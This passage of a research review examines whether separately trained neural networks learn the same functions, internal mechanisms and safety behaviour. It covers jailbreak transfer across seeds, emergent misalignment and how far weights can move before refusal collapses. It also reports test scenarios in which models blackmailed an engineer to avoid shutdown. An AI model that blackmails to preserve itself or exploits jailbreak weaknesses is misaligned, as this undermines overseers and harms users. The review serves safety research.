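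Larger networks can even succeed less often. When Zhao and colleagues widened the networks in the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range of widths because fewer seeds produced networks that could count beyond the training lengths. The networks that could do so kept improving as width increased. At the largest sizes, the failures disappeared from the counting task but not the addition task.

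In the grammar experiment, making the networks larger split them into groups. Three-layer networks formed a single group that was right about 70 per cent of the time and applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks could apply a rule consistently, but which rule they applied depended on the seed.

This suggests that scale removes differences that arise because some copies fail to learn a skill, but may not remove differences that arise because the training data fit more than one rule. The second case includes training in which a proxy earns the same reward as the intended goal. Changing the data helped in the grammar experiment. Average accuracy jumped from near 0 to about 80 per cent when sentences that favour the main-verb rule rose to 10 per cent of the statements in the training data. Even when all of those statements favoured it, some seeds learned the other rule.

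## Do different training runs build the same internal mechanisms?

Two copies of a network can agree on every test and still reach their answers in different ways, which might lead them to act differently on an input nobody has tried. If separate runs build the same internal mechanisms, researchers who take one trained model apart learn something about the others too. Otherwise they have to examine each new model from scratch. ("Mechanism" here means the internal computation.)

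### How researchers compare the insides of two networks

Researchers mainly use four methods, and each has a blind spot.

| Method | What it compares | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron matching | Single neurons, paired one to one | One network may spread over several neurons what another keeps in one |
| Representation similarity | The activity of a whole layer | A small part of the activity may matter a great deal to the output |
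| Feature comparison | Directions in the activity that a separate program picks out | Two runs of that program may disagree about the same network |
| Reverse engineering | The algorithm each network carries out | Researchers may leave parts unexplained, or describe the algorithm too coarsely or too finely |

For the second method, researchers record how every neuron in a layer responds to a set of inputs. Each input then becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the whole set becomes a cloud of points. The Procrustes distance rotates one network's cloud to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for pairs of directions, one in each cloud, along which the inputs vary together. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the same inputs produce similar responses in both layers. If A and B hold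 the centred responses, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, its linear version is

CKA = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ · ‖BBᵀ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if one cloud is a rotated copy of the other.

These measures can give opposite answers. Ding and colleagues compared BERT models pretrained from different seeds. According to a weighted form of CCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. According to CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than either was to layer 4 or 10 of its own model.

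CKA has a different weakness, in that it is insensitive to the loss of directions along which activity varies little. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance. They had to delete 97 per cent of them before CKA changed more than it does with a new seed. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the layer to judge whether a sentence was positive had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Under CKA's formula, if activity along one direction has 100 times the variance of activity along another, deleting the weaker direction lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99995, even if the network uses that direction to decide whether to refuse a request.

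### Adding on a clock

Reverse engineering is most advanced for modular addition, in which a sum starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number. On a clock face that number is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe two ways in which small transformers might do this. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already proposed the first, the clock algorithm:

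1. Place the numbers 0 to 11 on a circle, 30° apart, so that 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.
2. Add the two angles. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The answer 1, at 30°, scores 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

A network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, so step 2 requires multiplication:

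cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

A transformer can multiply with its attention mechanism. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed at a constant, and these seemed to use another method, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of pairs that sum to 1, such as 0 and 1 or 10 and 3, all lie on one line through the centre. Each other sum has its own line, and together the lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza. To find the answer, the network only has to identify the midpoint's line, which it can do with absolute values that ReLU units compute easily.

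The pizza algorithm's score for an answer is the clock's score multiplied by the cosine of half the angle between the two inputs. The correct answers therefore score as follows:

| Sum | Angle between the inputs | Clock | Pizza |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 30° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 150° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8, which sum to 10, is also the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish the two sums. Zhong and colleagues' networks added modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, and used several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers kept only three circles, a clock network still got every sum right, but a pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4 per cent, and to 32.8 per cent with only one circle.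 Networks that behave identically when intact can therefore fail differently when someone alters them.

The architecture strongly affected which algorithm appeared. As Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from constant to normal, networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched later. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms at once, and others used neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, met a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of this task.

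### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. That method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, 10 + 3 modulo 12 can be found by working modulo 3 and modulo 4. The sum leaves remainder 1 in both cases, and 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 that does, so the answer is 1.

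The networks carry out an approximate version, which also works for prime moduli such as 59. Each neuron responds when the answer lies in a certain stretch of one circle. Many wrong answers lie in the same stretch, but few of them also lie in the right stretches of the other circles, so a handful of circles is enough to pick out the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

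In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues deny that trained networks use the clock at all. They looked at the signals that reach a group of first-layer neurons sharing one circle. In networks thought to use the clock, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, these signals formed the flat disc that averaging produces. In networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, the signals formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A simple projection turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count all these networks as one family.

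Their proof assumes that each first-layer neuron responds to the sum of two waves, one for each input. Measurements on hundreds of trained networks support this, but only for modular addition. The networks with normal and constant attention were also very similar rather than identical. Much of the dispute is about which differences count:

| Level of description | Do the networks match? |
| --- | --- |
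| Answers | Yes |
| General strategy | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of the first-layer signals | Disc or torus, depending on how the network combines its inputs |
| Order of the numbers on the circles | No, it varies between networks |
| Weights | No |

Researchers comparing more capable models would face a similar choice about the level of description. Two models might both predict the results of each action and pick the action with the best results, but rank results differently. Researchers who described only the shared strategy would class the models as the same and miss the difference that matters most for alignment.

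### Fifty networks that classify elliptic curves

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compared weights, behaviour and mechanisms in one set of 50 small transformers, trained from different seeds to tell whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or rank 1. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. It has finitely many solutions in fractions if its rank is 0, and infinitely many if its rank is 1. The input was the first 128 terms of a sequence that comes from counting the curve's solutions modulo prime numbers. The terms at prime positions determine the rest; for example, the sixth term is the second times the third.

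Konda measured barriers in accuracy instead of loss, defining the barrier between two networks as 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the straight line between them. Over the 1,225 pairs, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, so no two networks were linearly connected. The mean was 0.556, which corresponds to an accuracy of 44 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. At the largest barrier, the mixed network got 89 per cent of curves wrong, which suggests that it could still separate the two kinds but had mostly swapped their labels.

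Konda did not match the networks' neurons before mixing their weights. Permutation symmetry alone could produce barriers like these, as Konda acknowledges, so the barriers don't show that the networks lie in separate regions.

The networks' answers were much more alike than their weights. On average, two networks agreed on 99.2 per cent of test curves, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8 per cent. Most of this agreement follows from their accuracy of about 99 per cent, because two such networks with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 98.2 per cent of curves. The observed figure implies that a typical pair shared about half their mistakes, which is better evidence than the overall agreement rate that they learned nearly the same function. The test curves were of the same kind as the training curves, so the result doesn't show how the networks would compare on unfamiliar ones.

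All 50 networks directed more attention to prime positions than to the others, typically about 6.5 times as much. But the attention a position received was a poor predictor of its effect on the answer. In the network Konda studied most closely, position 11 was one of the two that received the most attention, but replacing its signal with one from another curve had little effect. The same replacement at position 31, which received almost no attention, had the largest effect of any position.

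In the same network, 20 of the 512 neurons in one layer carried enough information to separate the two kinds of curve almost perfectly. The most informative neuron weighted each prime p nearly in proportion to log(p)/p. Number theorists use the same weights in the Mestre–Nagao sum, an established way to estimate rank. Konda checked the other 49 networks only for the same broad structure, so they may not all contain this circuit.

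### Comparing features in language models

Nobody can yet extract a complete algorithm from a large language model, so researchers often compare features instead. They usually find these with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a direction in the layer's activation space. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as percentage signs.

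In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Both autoencoders in a pair used the same layer of the same language model and saw the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then matched the features one to one and counted a pair of features as shared if their directions were similar enough. The two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features for Pythia 160M and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries were larger. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the others, and many of these had a clear meaning.

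This experiment varied the dictionary while keeping the model fixed. So two separately trained models could be identical even if their dictionaries shared only 30 per cent of their features.

The missing features may also matter less than one would expect from the percentages. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features which recur across autoencoders carry most of the information the model uses to make predictions. Features that don't recur have little effect individually, and groups of them often represent the same small part of the model's activity in different ways. Similarly, two maps of the same ground might use different directions, one north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

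In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. At the middle layers, at least 99 per cent of features had a close match in another copy's dictionary. Yet a dictionary trained on one copy usually failed on the others, and from the middle of the network onwards it reconstructed their activity worse than predicting the average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between each pair of copies, as in the Procrustes distance, the same dictionary recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variation. The rotations looked completely random. McCann concludes that the copies compute the same function in differently rotated coordinates.

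The dictionaries match too closely before the rotation, which weakens that conclusion. If one copy's directions were a random rotation of another's, the best match in a space of this size would typically have a similarity below 0.2, but McCann found an average above 0.9. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and kept some of the resemblance. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared seed inflated the matches in another study.

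Second, good reconstruction doesn't require shared features. In a smaller model that McCann trained to check brackets, a dictionary reconstructed random noise with the same average and spread as the real activity almost as well as it reconstructed the real activity. A stricter test is whether a feature responds to the same words in both copies. In Pythia, the average correlation between responses rose from nearly 0 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so the copies' features matched only partly.

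McCann also tested steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the outputs of other copies 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the outputs of the copy they came from. A safety measure that uses steering vectors could therefore have a large, unintended effect if developers applied it unchanged to a model from a new training run. McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first would solve this problem, but the main evidence offered is that unrotated vectors fail.

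The bracket-checking models gave nearly identical outputs, but their weights still differed after alignment. A component's importance in one model only roughly predicted its importance in another, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the models learn from different kinds of data. A model trained on photographs and a model trained on text would then represent the world in similar ways, because the same world produced both kinds of data.

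To test this, they used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the 10 other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They then used a language model to find the 10 other captions most similar to that image's caption, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models.

Critics have since questioned the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that model size alone can raise similarity scores. Some measures give wide layers a positive score even when they are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score: two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to estimate the score expected by chance,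 and counted only similarity above it. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still tended to agree on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures in this comparison differ in scale and in what they compare, which makes the contrast hard to interpret.

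The agreement about neighbours is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million images and captions, and the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many items to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with photographs of other cars at the same angle, while a language model might match the photograph's caption with captions about the same make. The models still agreed about broad categories.

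Researchers disagree about what the remaining similarity means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of it may come from accidental correlations, while *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports convergence among models that learn to predict an environment, within limits set by their architecture. Koepke and colleagues found that two models of the same kind of data continued to agree as the collection grew, which is their most relevant result for training runs that differ only in their seed. These runs share both data and architecture, so they have even more in common, and doubts about the similarity between image and text models give little reason to expect the runs to differ.

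### Shared concepts and separate goals

Even networks whose representations match perfectly could have different goals. In the two-weight network from the first section, every solution receives the same shape and colour signals, so any similarity measure applied to those signals would give a perfect score. The solutions still behave differently because they use the same information differently.

If every language model forms the same concepts, that supports one premise of Wentworth's argument for alignment by default. It doesn't show whether a model will act on its concept of what users want or on its concept of what they will approve of. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT had identical representations when fine-tuning began, yet they ended up differing widely from one another in how they treated sentences with swapped nouns.

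Different internals don't imply different goals either. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies in which models continued to behave compatibly even though their representations did not match. McCann's bracket-checking models are a similar case.

Shared representations would help most with inspection. If researchers found the direction that represents "the user will approve" in one model, they could fit a rotation and look for its counterpart in the next run. They would then have to test whether strengthening or removing it changed the model's behaviour, because finding it would not show that it had any effect. Similarly, the attention on position 11 in Konda's network revealed little about what determined its answer.

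## Does repeating safety training reproduce the same behaviour?

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated safety training and compared how 150 finished models responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get past a model's safety training. Models built on the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same jailbreaks, while models from separate pretraining runs failed on noticeably different ones, even when the runs used the same data.

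### The same safety training for 75 base models

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection of language models. Its developers put together 25 data recipes, each a choice of text sources and filters, and trained three models of a billion weights each on every recipe. The three differed only in their seed, which set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples. The training first used example answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and then comparisons between better and worse answers.

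The researchers gave every finished model each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request on one attempt and fulfil it on the next. A separate program, WildGuard, classified each answer as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals. To compare two models, the researchers measured the correlation between the models' failure rates across all the prompts.

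Twenty answers still give only a rough estimate. If a model's true failure rate on a prompt is 30 per cent, the measured rate will typically be off by about 10 points, so even two identical models would not correlate at 1. To correct for this, the researchers split each model's answers into two halves and measured the correlation h between the failure rates in the two halves. Two standard formulas then remove the effect of the noise:

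reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

If h is 0.8 for both models, each has a reliability of 0.89, and a measured correlation of 0.72 becomes 0.81.

### Where the models fail

The table compares pairs of models by what they have in common besides their architecture and safety training. The third column gives the share of prompts on which the second model failed at least nine times in ten, out of those on which the first model did. The last column covers templates, which are standard wordings that the tests combine with many different requests. It shows how often two templates separated by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model were in the reverse order on the other.

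| What the two models share | Correlation | Near-certain failures that recur | Template leads that reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

One model's failure rates predict about 97 per cent of the variation in another's when both come from the same pretraining run, 66 per cent when they come from separate runs on the same data, and 61 per cent when they were trained on different data, as measured by squared correlation. A new pretraining run therefore removes about a third of the predictability, and changing the data as well removes little more. This order held in all 25 recipes.

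Models from separate runs agree partly because some prompts are easy or hard for every model. Chang and colleagues could correct for this on 1,212 prompts, which combined 300 requests with 91 templates, by subtracting estimates of how strong each template was and how readily the model refused each request. On these prompts, the correction raised the difference in correlation between pairs of models that shared a pretraining run and pairs that shared only a recipe from 0.210 to 0.525. The pretraining run therefore has a particularly strong effect on which combinations of request and template succeed in bypassing refusal.

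Researchers could identify a model's origin from its pattern of failures. Each of the 75 runs had two safety-trained models. The researchers took one from each run and searched the other 75 for the model with the most similar failure rates. This was always the other model from the same run, and with only 50 randomly chosen prompts it still was 98 per cent of the time. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar base model was much harder, and worked for 24 of 50 models.

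The most effective attack template on one model was also the most effective on its sibling in 67 per cent of pairs, but in only 27 per cent of pairs when the second model came from another run of the same recipe. Jailbreaks still largely carry over between runs. The tenth of prompts that worked best against one model worked only about 7 per cent less often against a model from another run. Testers can therefore treat an attack found on one model as a good warning about the next, but they cannot rely on the attacks ranking in the same order.

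### The seed does not fix the outcome

If the seed determined which jailbreaks work, a developer could reproduce a model's weak points by using the same seed again. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one base model twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. But the chips that train large models can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so the runs gradually diverge.

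After safety training, models from these same-seed runs correlated at only 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models trained on the same recipe with different seeds and 0.985 for siblings from a single run. The original run used different hardware and software from the two reruns, but this doesn't seem to explain the low correlation, since the reruns correlated with each other (0.851) about as weakly as they did with the original (0.839 and 0.842).

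The researchers also trained pairs of models that shared only their starting weights or only their data order. Both kinds of pairs correlated at 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. All these comparisons involve only a few base models, so they can't rule out small effects.

This result is less surprising given the butterfly effect experiments, in which changing one weight at the start of training was enough to send an image classifier to a different basin. The high correlation between siblings also fits the finding that networks that share a long early stretch of training tend to stay in one basin. Chang and colleagues didn't measure loss barriers, though, so their models might all lie in one connected region of low loss and still fail on different prompts. They also compared only finished base models, so their results don't show when in pretraining the differences arise.

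### How often a model fails is a different matter

Correlation doesn't depend on a model's overall failure rate. Suppose one model fails on four prompts 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time, and another fails on the same prompts 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. Their correlation is 1, yet the second model fails half as often. Conversely, two models could each fail on half of all prompts but never on the same ones.

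Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the overall failure rate separately and divided its variance between three causes:

| Cause | Share of variance | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The intervals are wide, but these results clearly differ from the earlier ones. The data recipe probably has the largest influence on how many jailbreaks work, although changing it hardly affects which ones work once the pretraining run has changed. The post-training seed noticeably affects how often a model fails but barely changes where it fails.

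A developer who compares two data recipes by training one model on each can easily pick the wrong one. In 23.4 per cent of such comparisons, the recipe whose single model had the lower failure rate had the higher average across all six of its models. A single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes' averages differed from one another. Averaging over three base models, each with one round of safety training, reduced that error to 1.99 points.

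Repeating only the safety training would help less. The base model and the post-training seed together account for 51 per cent of the variance. Averaging over many post-training seeds could remove at most the 19 per cent that comes from the seed, which would still leave an error of about 2.7 points. This is awkward for developers because pretraining is usually the most expensive stage to repeat.

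These results also limit how well a fix for one model carries over to the next. A better recipe might reliably lower the failure rate from, say, 30 to 20 per cent, but the remaining failures would be partly different after each pretraining run. A developer who had blocked the jailbreaks that worked on one model would have to search again for those that work on the next.

### How far the result can be trusted

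The weakest part of the experiment is its judge, WildGuard, which often mislabelled refusals of jailbreak prompts. The models' average failure rate on these prompts was 52.8 per cent by WildGuard's labels, but 27.8 per cent after an audit of those labels. If WildGuard mislabelled the similar answers of sibling models in the same way, those models would appear more alike than they are.

To check for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. By their labels, the correlation between siblings was 0.156 higher than the correlation between models from separate runs. By the judge's labels on the same answers, it was 0.203 higher. The interval around the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so siblings probably do correlate more strongly among these four models, but how much more is uncertain. A model that fails to refuse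 doesn't necessarily give dangerous help, especially when it is this small.

All the base models belong to one family. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of three of them with different safety data, and the difference between siblings and separate runs barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.178. In one recipe, the difference was 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for a billion.

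Results at these three sizes are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Fehlauer and colleagues found that copies of larger models become alike faster, which is a reason to expect more agreement at scale. But their copies agreed least on rare tokens, and jailbreaks are also unusual text. A direct test would take a lot of computing, since another group needed about 15,000 GPU hours for each pretraining run of a model with seven billion weights.

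### Seeds, final data and inherited biases

Earlier safety studies varied only the later stages of training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on ordinary instruction data, using five seeds for each set-up, and then gave them 440 unsafe requests. Every fine-tuned model was less safe than the original, but the size of the change varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, one model fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another.

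Part of that range is probably noise. With 440 requests, independent chance errors could give the scores a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so five equally safe models could easily span 4 or 5 points. The 9-point range was also the widest of many. Fraser and colleagues got different scores when they tested the same model repeatedly, and the differences were generally larger for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

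Lu and colleagues found that safety text at the end of pretraining helps a model's refusals survive preference training, and they saw the same effect when training on an unrelated task. They trained two of their copies of the model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, without rewarding or penalising refusals. Both copies ended up answering correctly about 59 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the copy that had last trained on ordinary web text, but by only 6.1 points in the copy that had last trained on safety text.

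These differences are in how often a model refuses, so they fit Chang and colleagues' finding that pretraining data explains a large share of the variance. The protection also affects refusal more than harm, since the two copies differed at most weakly in how often a classifier labelled their answers harmful.

Cognitive biases also depend heavily on the base model. A language model shows one such bias, the framing effect, if it prefers a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, with three seeds each time, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

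Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same instruction data. Grouping the models by base scored 0.104 on a measure of how well the groups fit, which runs from −1 to 1, while grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlap a great deal. Individual biases also varied between seeds, and some that were strong with one seed nearly vanished with another. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that fine-tuning only adjusts them.

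Their experiment can't show which part of pretraining is responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and data. Chang and colleagues separated the effect of the run from the effect of its data, and found that the run mattered more for jailbreaks. The same may not be true of cognitive biases.

Chang and colleagues cite a study of BERT models in which changing the fine-tuning seed affected answers on ordinary tasks more than changing the pretraining seed did. This may be because BERT's fine-tuning seed usually also sets the final layer's starting weights.

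The content of the training examples can determine how much the seed matters. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model with 27 billion weights to write shorter, plainer answers, then asked it ambiguous questions about social groups, where the right response is that there isn't enough information. The model committed to an answer 0.82 points more often on average after training on the restyled answers, and 1.53 points less often after training on the original answers.

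With three seeds each, these two ranges didn't overlap, so the result was repeatable. But when the training answers were short and kept their expressions of doubt, the results varied widely between seeds. How stable the results are may therefore depend on the training examples.

### When narrow harmful training spreads

Repeated training can also lead to the same bad behaviour. If developers fine-tune a safety-trained assistant on insecure computer code, or on bad advice in one field, it may start giving harmful answers to harmless questions about other things, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model trained on bad financial advice could fit its training data just by giving bad financial advice and behaving well everywhere else, so emergent misalignment is a case of underspecification. This raises the question of whether training can be made to find the less harmful solution.

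Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a solution by changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps rises and falls. Raising the step size again late in training might move a model from one minimum to another. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using 29 schedules according to the conference abstract.

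The models generally became more misaligned as their training loss fell, so a useful alternative had to combine a similar or lower loss with better behaviour on unrelated questions. To search for one, Zhang and colleagues looked at every pair of runs in which the lower-loss run also behaved better, and recorded the largest difference in behaviour. That difference shrank steadily as they tested more answers, which suggests that the apparent exceptions were mostly noise. None of the schedules gave a meaningful improvement.

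They note that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that share the problem. Either way, changing the schedule is a fairly weak way to search for a better solution, and they tried it on only one model and one dataset, so the result doesn't show that none exists. An earlier study they cite reports that training reaches broad misalignment much more easily than misalignment confined to one field. This resembles the two-weight network, where training almost always misses the aligned segment.

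Different harmful data can have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports. On questions outside those fields, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. Similar rates don't show that the models misbehaved on the same questions, but all three also became more likely, by nearly the same amount on average, to give a fixed set of bad answers taken from the medical model.

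The model's state before the harmful training seems to partly determine which questions bring out the bad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity on each question before that training and used it to predict how harmful the answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation between questions. The harmful data must account for some of the rest, since otherwise every harmful data set would have the same effect on a given question.

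The results are less stable when the data change in ways that seem unimportant. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage produced emergent misalignment. In the second, about 40 safe examples removed most of it. The model stayed aligned even when the risky advice returned, so the brief correction seemed to have a lasting effect.

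But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths match, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. The apparent protection had come largely from the length of the answers. Their main test used only eight questions, with 50 answers to each, and they studied only one base model in detail, so the size of the effect may differ with other questions or models.

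The two papers are compatible, because one varied the schedule with the data fixed and the other changed the data. Together they suggest that a result can hold across many changes to the course of training and still depend on a property of the data that nobody meant to test. A developer who repeats safety training with slightly different examples can't assume that it will work as before.

### Two ways to pass the same test

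Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to stop models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
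| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two copies did equally well on this test but behaved differently in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did little to reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the copy trained to give advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

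The BERT copies showed the same problem on a small scale, but in Kutasov and colleagues' study the differences came from the training data rather than the seed. They compared training sets and didn't set out to measure how much repeated runs of one recipe differ. Their results show that a better recipe can lower the rate of misbehaviour, but not whether a second run would misbehave in the same situations.

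They also found that early differences can last. They first trained three of four versions of a smaller model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning to make them less harmful. The three trained on the documents started this stage better behaved and remained so. Earlier differences also survived an identical later stage in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

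Other evidence suggests that a safety method that works on one model may also work on others, at least for failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

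Anthropic's interpretability team is more cautious about what such training achieves. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if part of its safety training applied only to the Claude character.

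## How far can an aligned model's weights move before its behaviour changes?

A safety-trained model's weights rarely stay fixed. Developers compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, and their customers fine-tune it for other tasks. Each change moves the model to a new point in weight space. How far it can move before it stops refusing harmful requests depends greatly on the direction. Most of these experiments measure only refusal, which is one part of alignment.

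### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) pushed four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion weights away from their trained settings:

1. Draw a random direction in weight space, and rescale it so that a step of size 1 in any layer is as long as that layer's own weights.
2. Move the weights a fraction α of that step, forwards or backwards.
3. Give the resulting model 80 harmful requests and record the attack success rate, which is the percentage it doesn't refuse.
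4. Repeat with other values of α.

Near the original weights, the attack success rate hardly changed. Past a certain distance, it jumped almost like a step function, and the models stopped refusing altogether. Peng and colleagues named the region within that distance the safety basin. The models' general abilities instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually with distance.

A program detected refusals by looking for typical phrases, which can misclassify responses. When the researchers gave a base model the chat model's prompt format, it sometimes repeated its instructions, and the program counted this as a refusal. But the basin also appeared with other measures and other sets of requests, and models outside it still wrote fluent text.

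To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined the VISAGE score, where S(α) is the attack success rate in per cent:

VISAGE = average over α from −0.5 to 0.5 of [100 − S(α)]

They average this over three random directions. A model that refuses everything up to a distance of 0.3 and nothing beyond it would score 60. But the published formula averages only over points where S is below 100. Taken literally, that excludes every point beyond 0.3, so the same model would score 100 however narrow its basin was.

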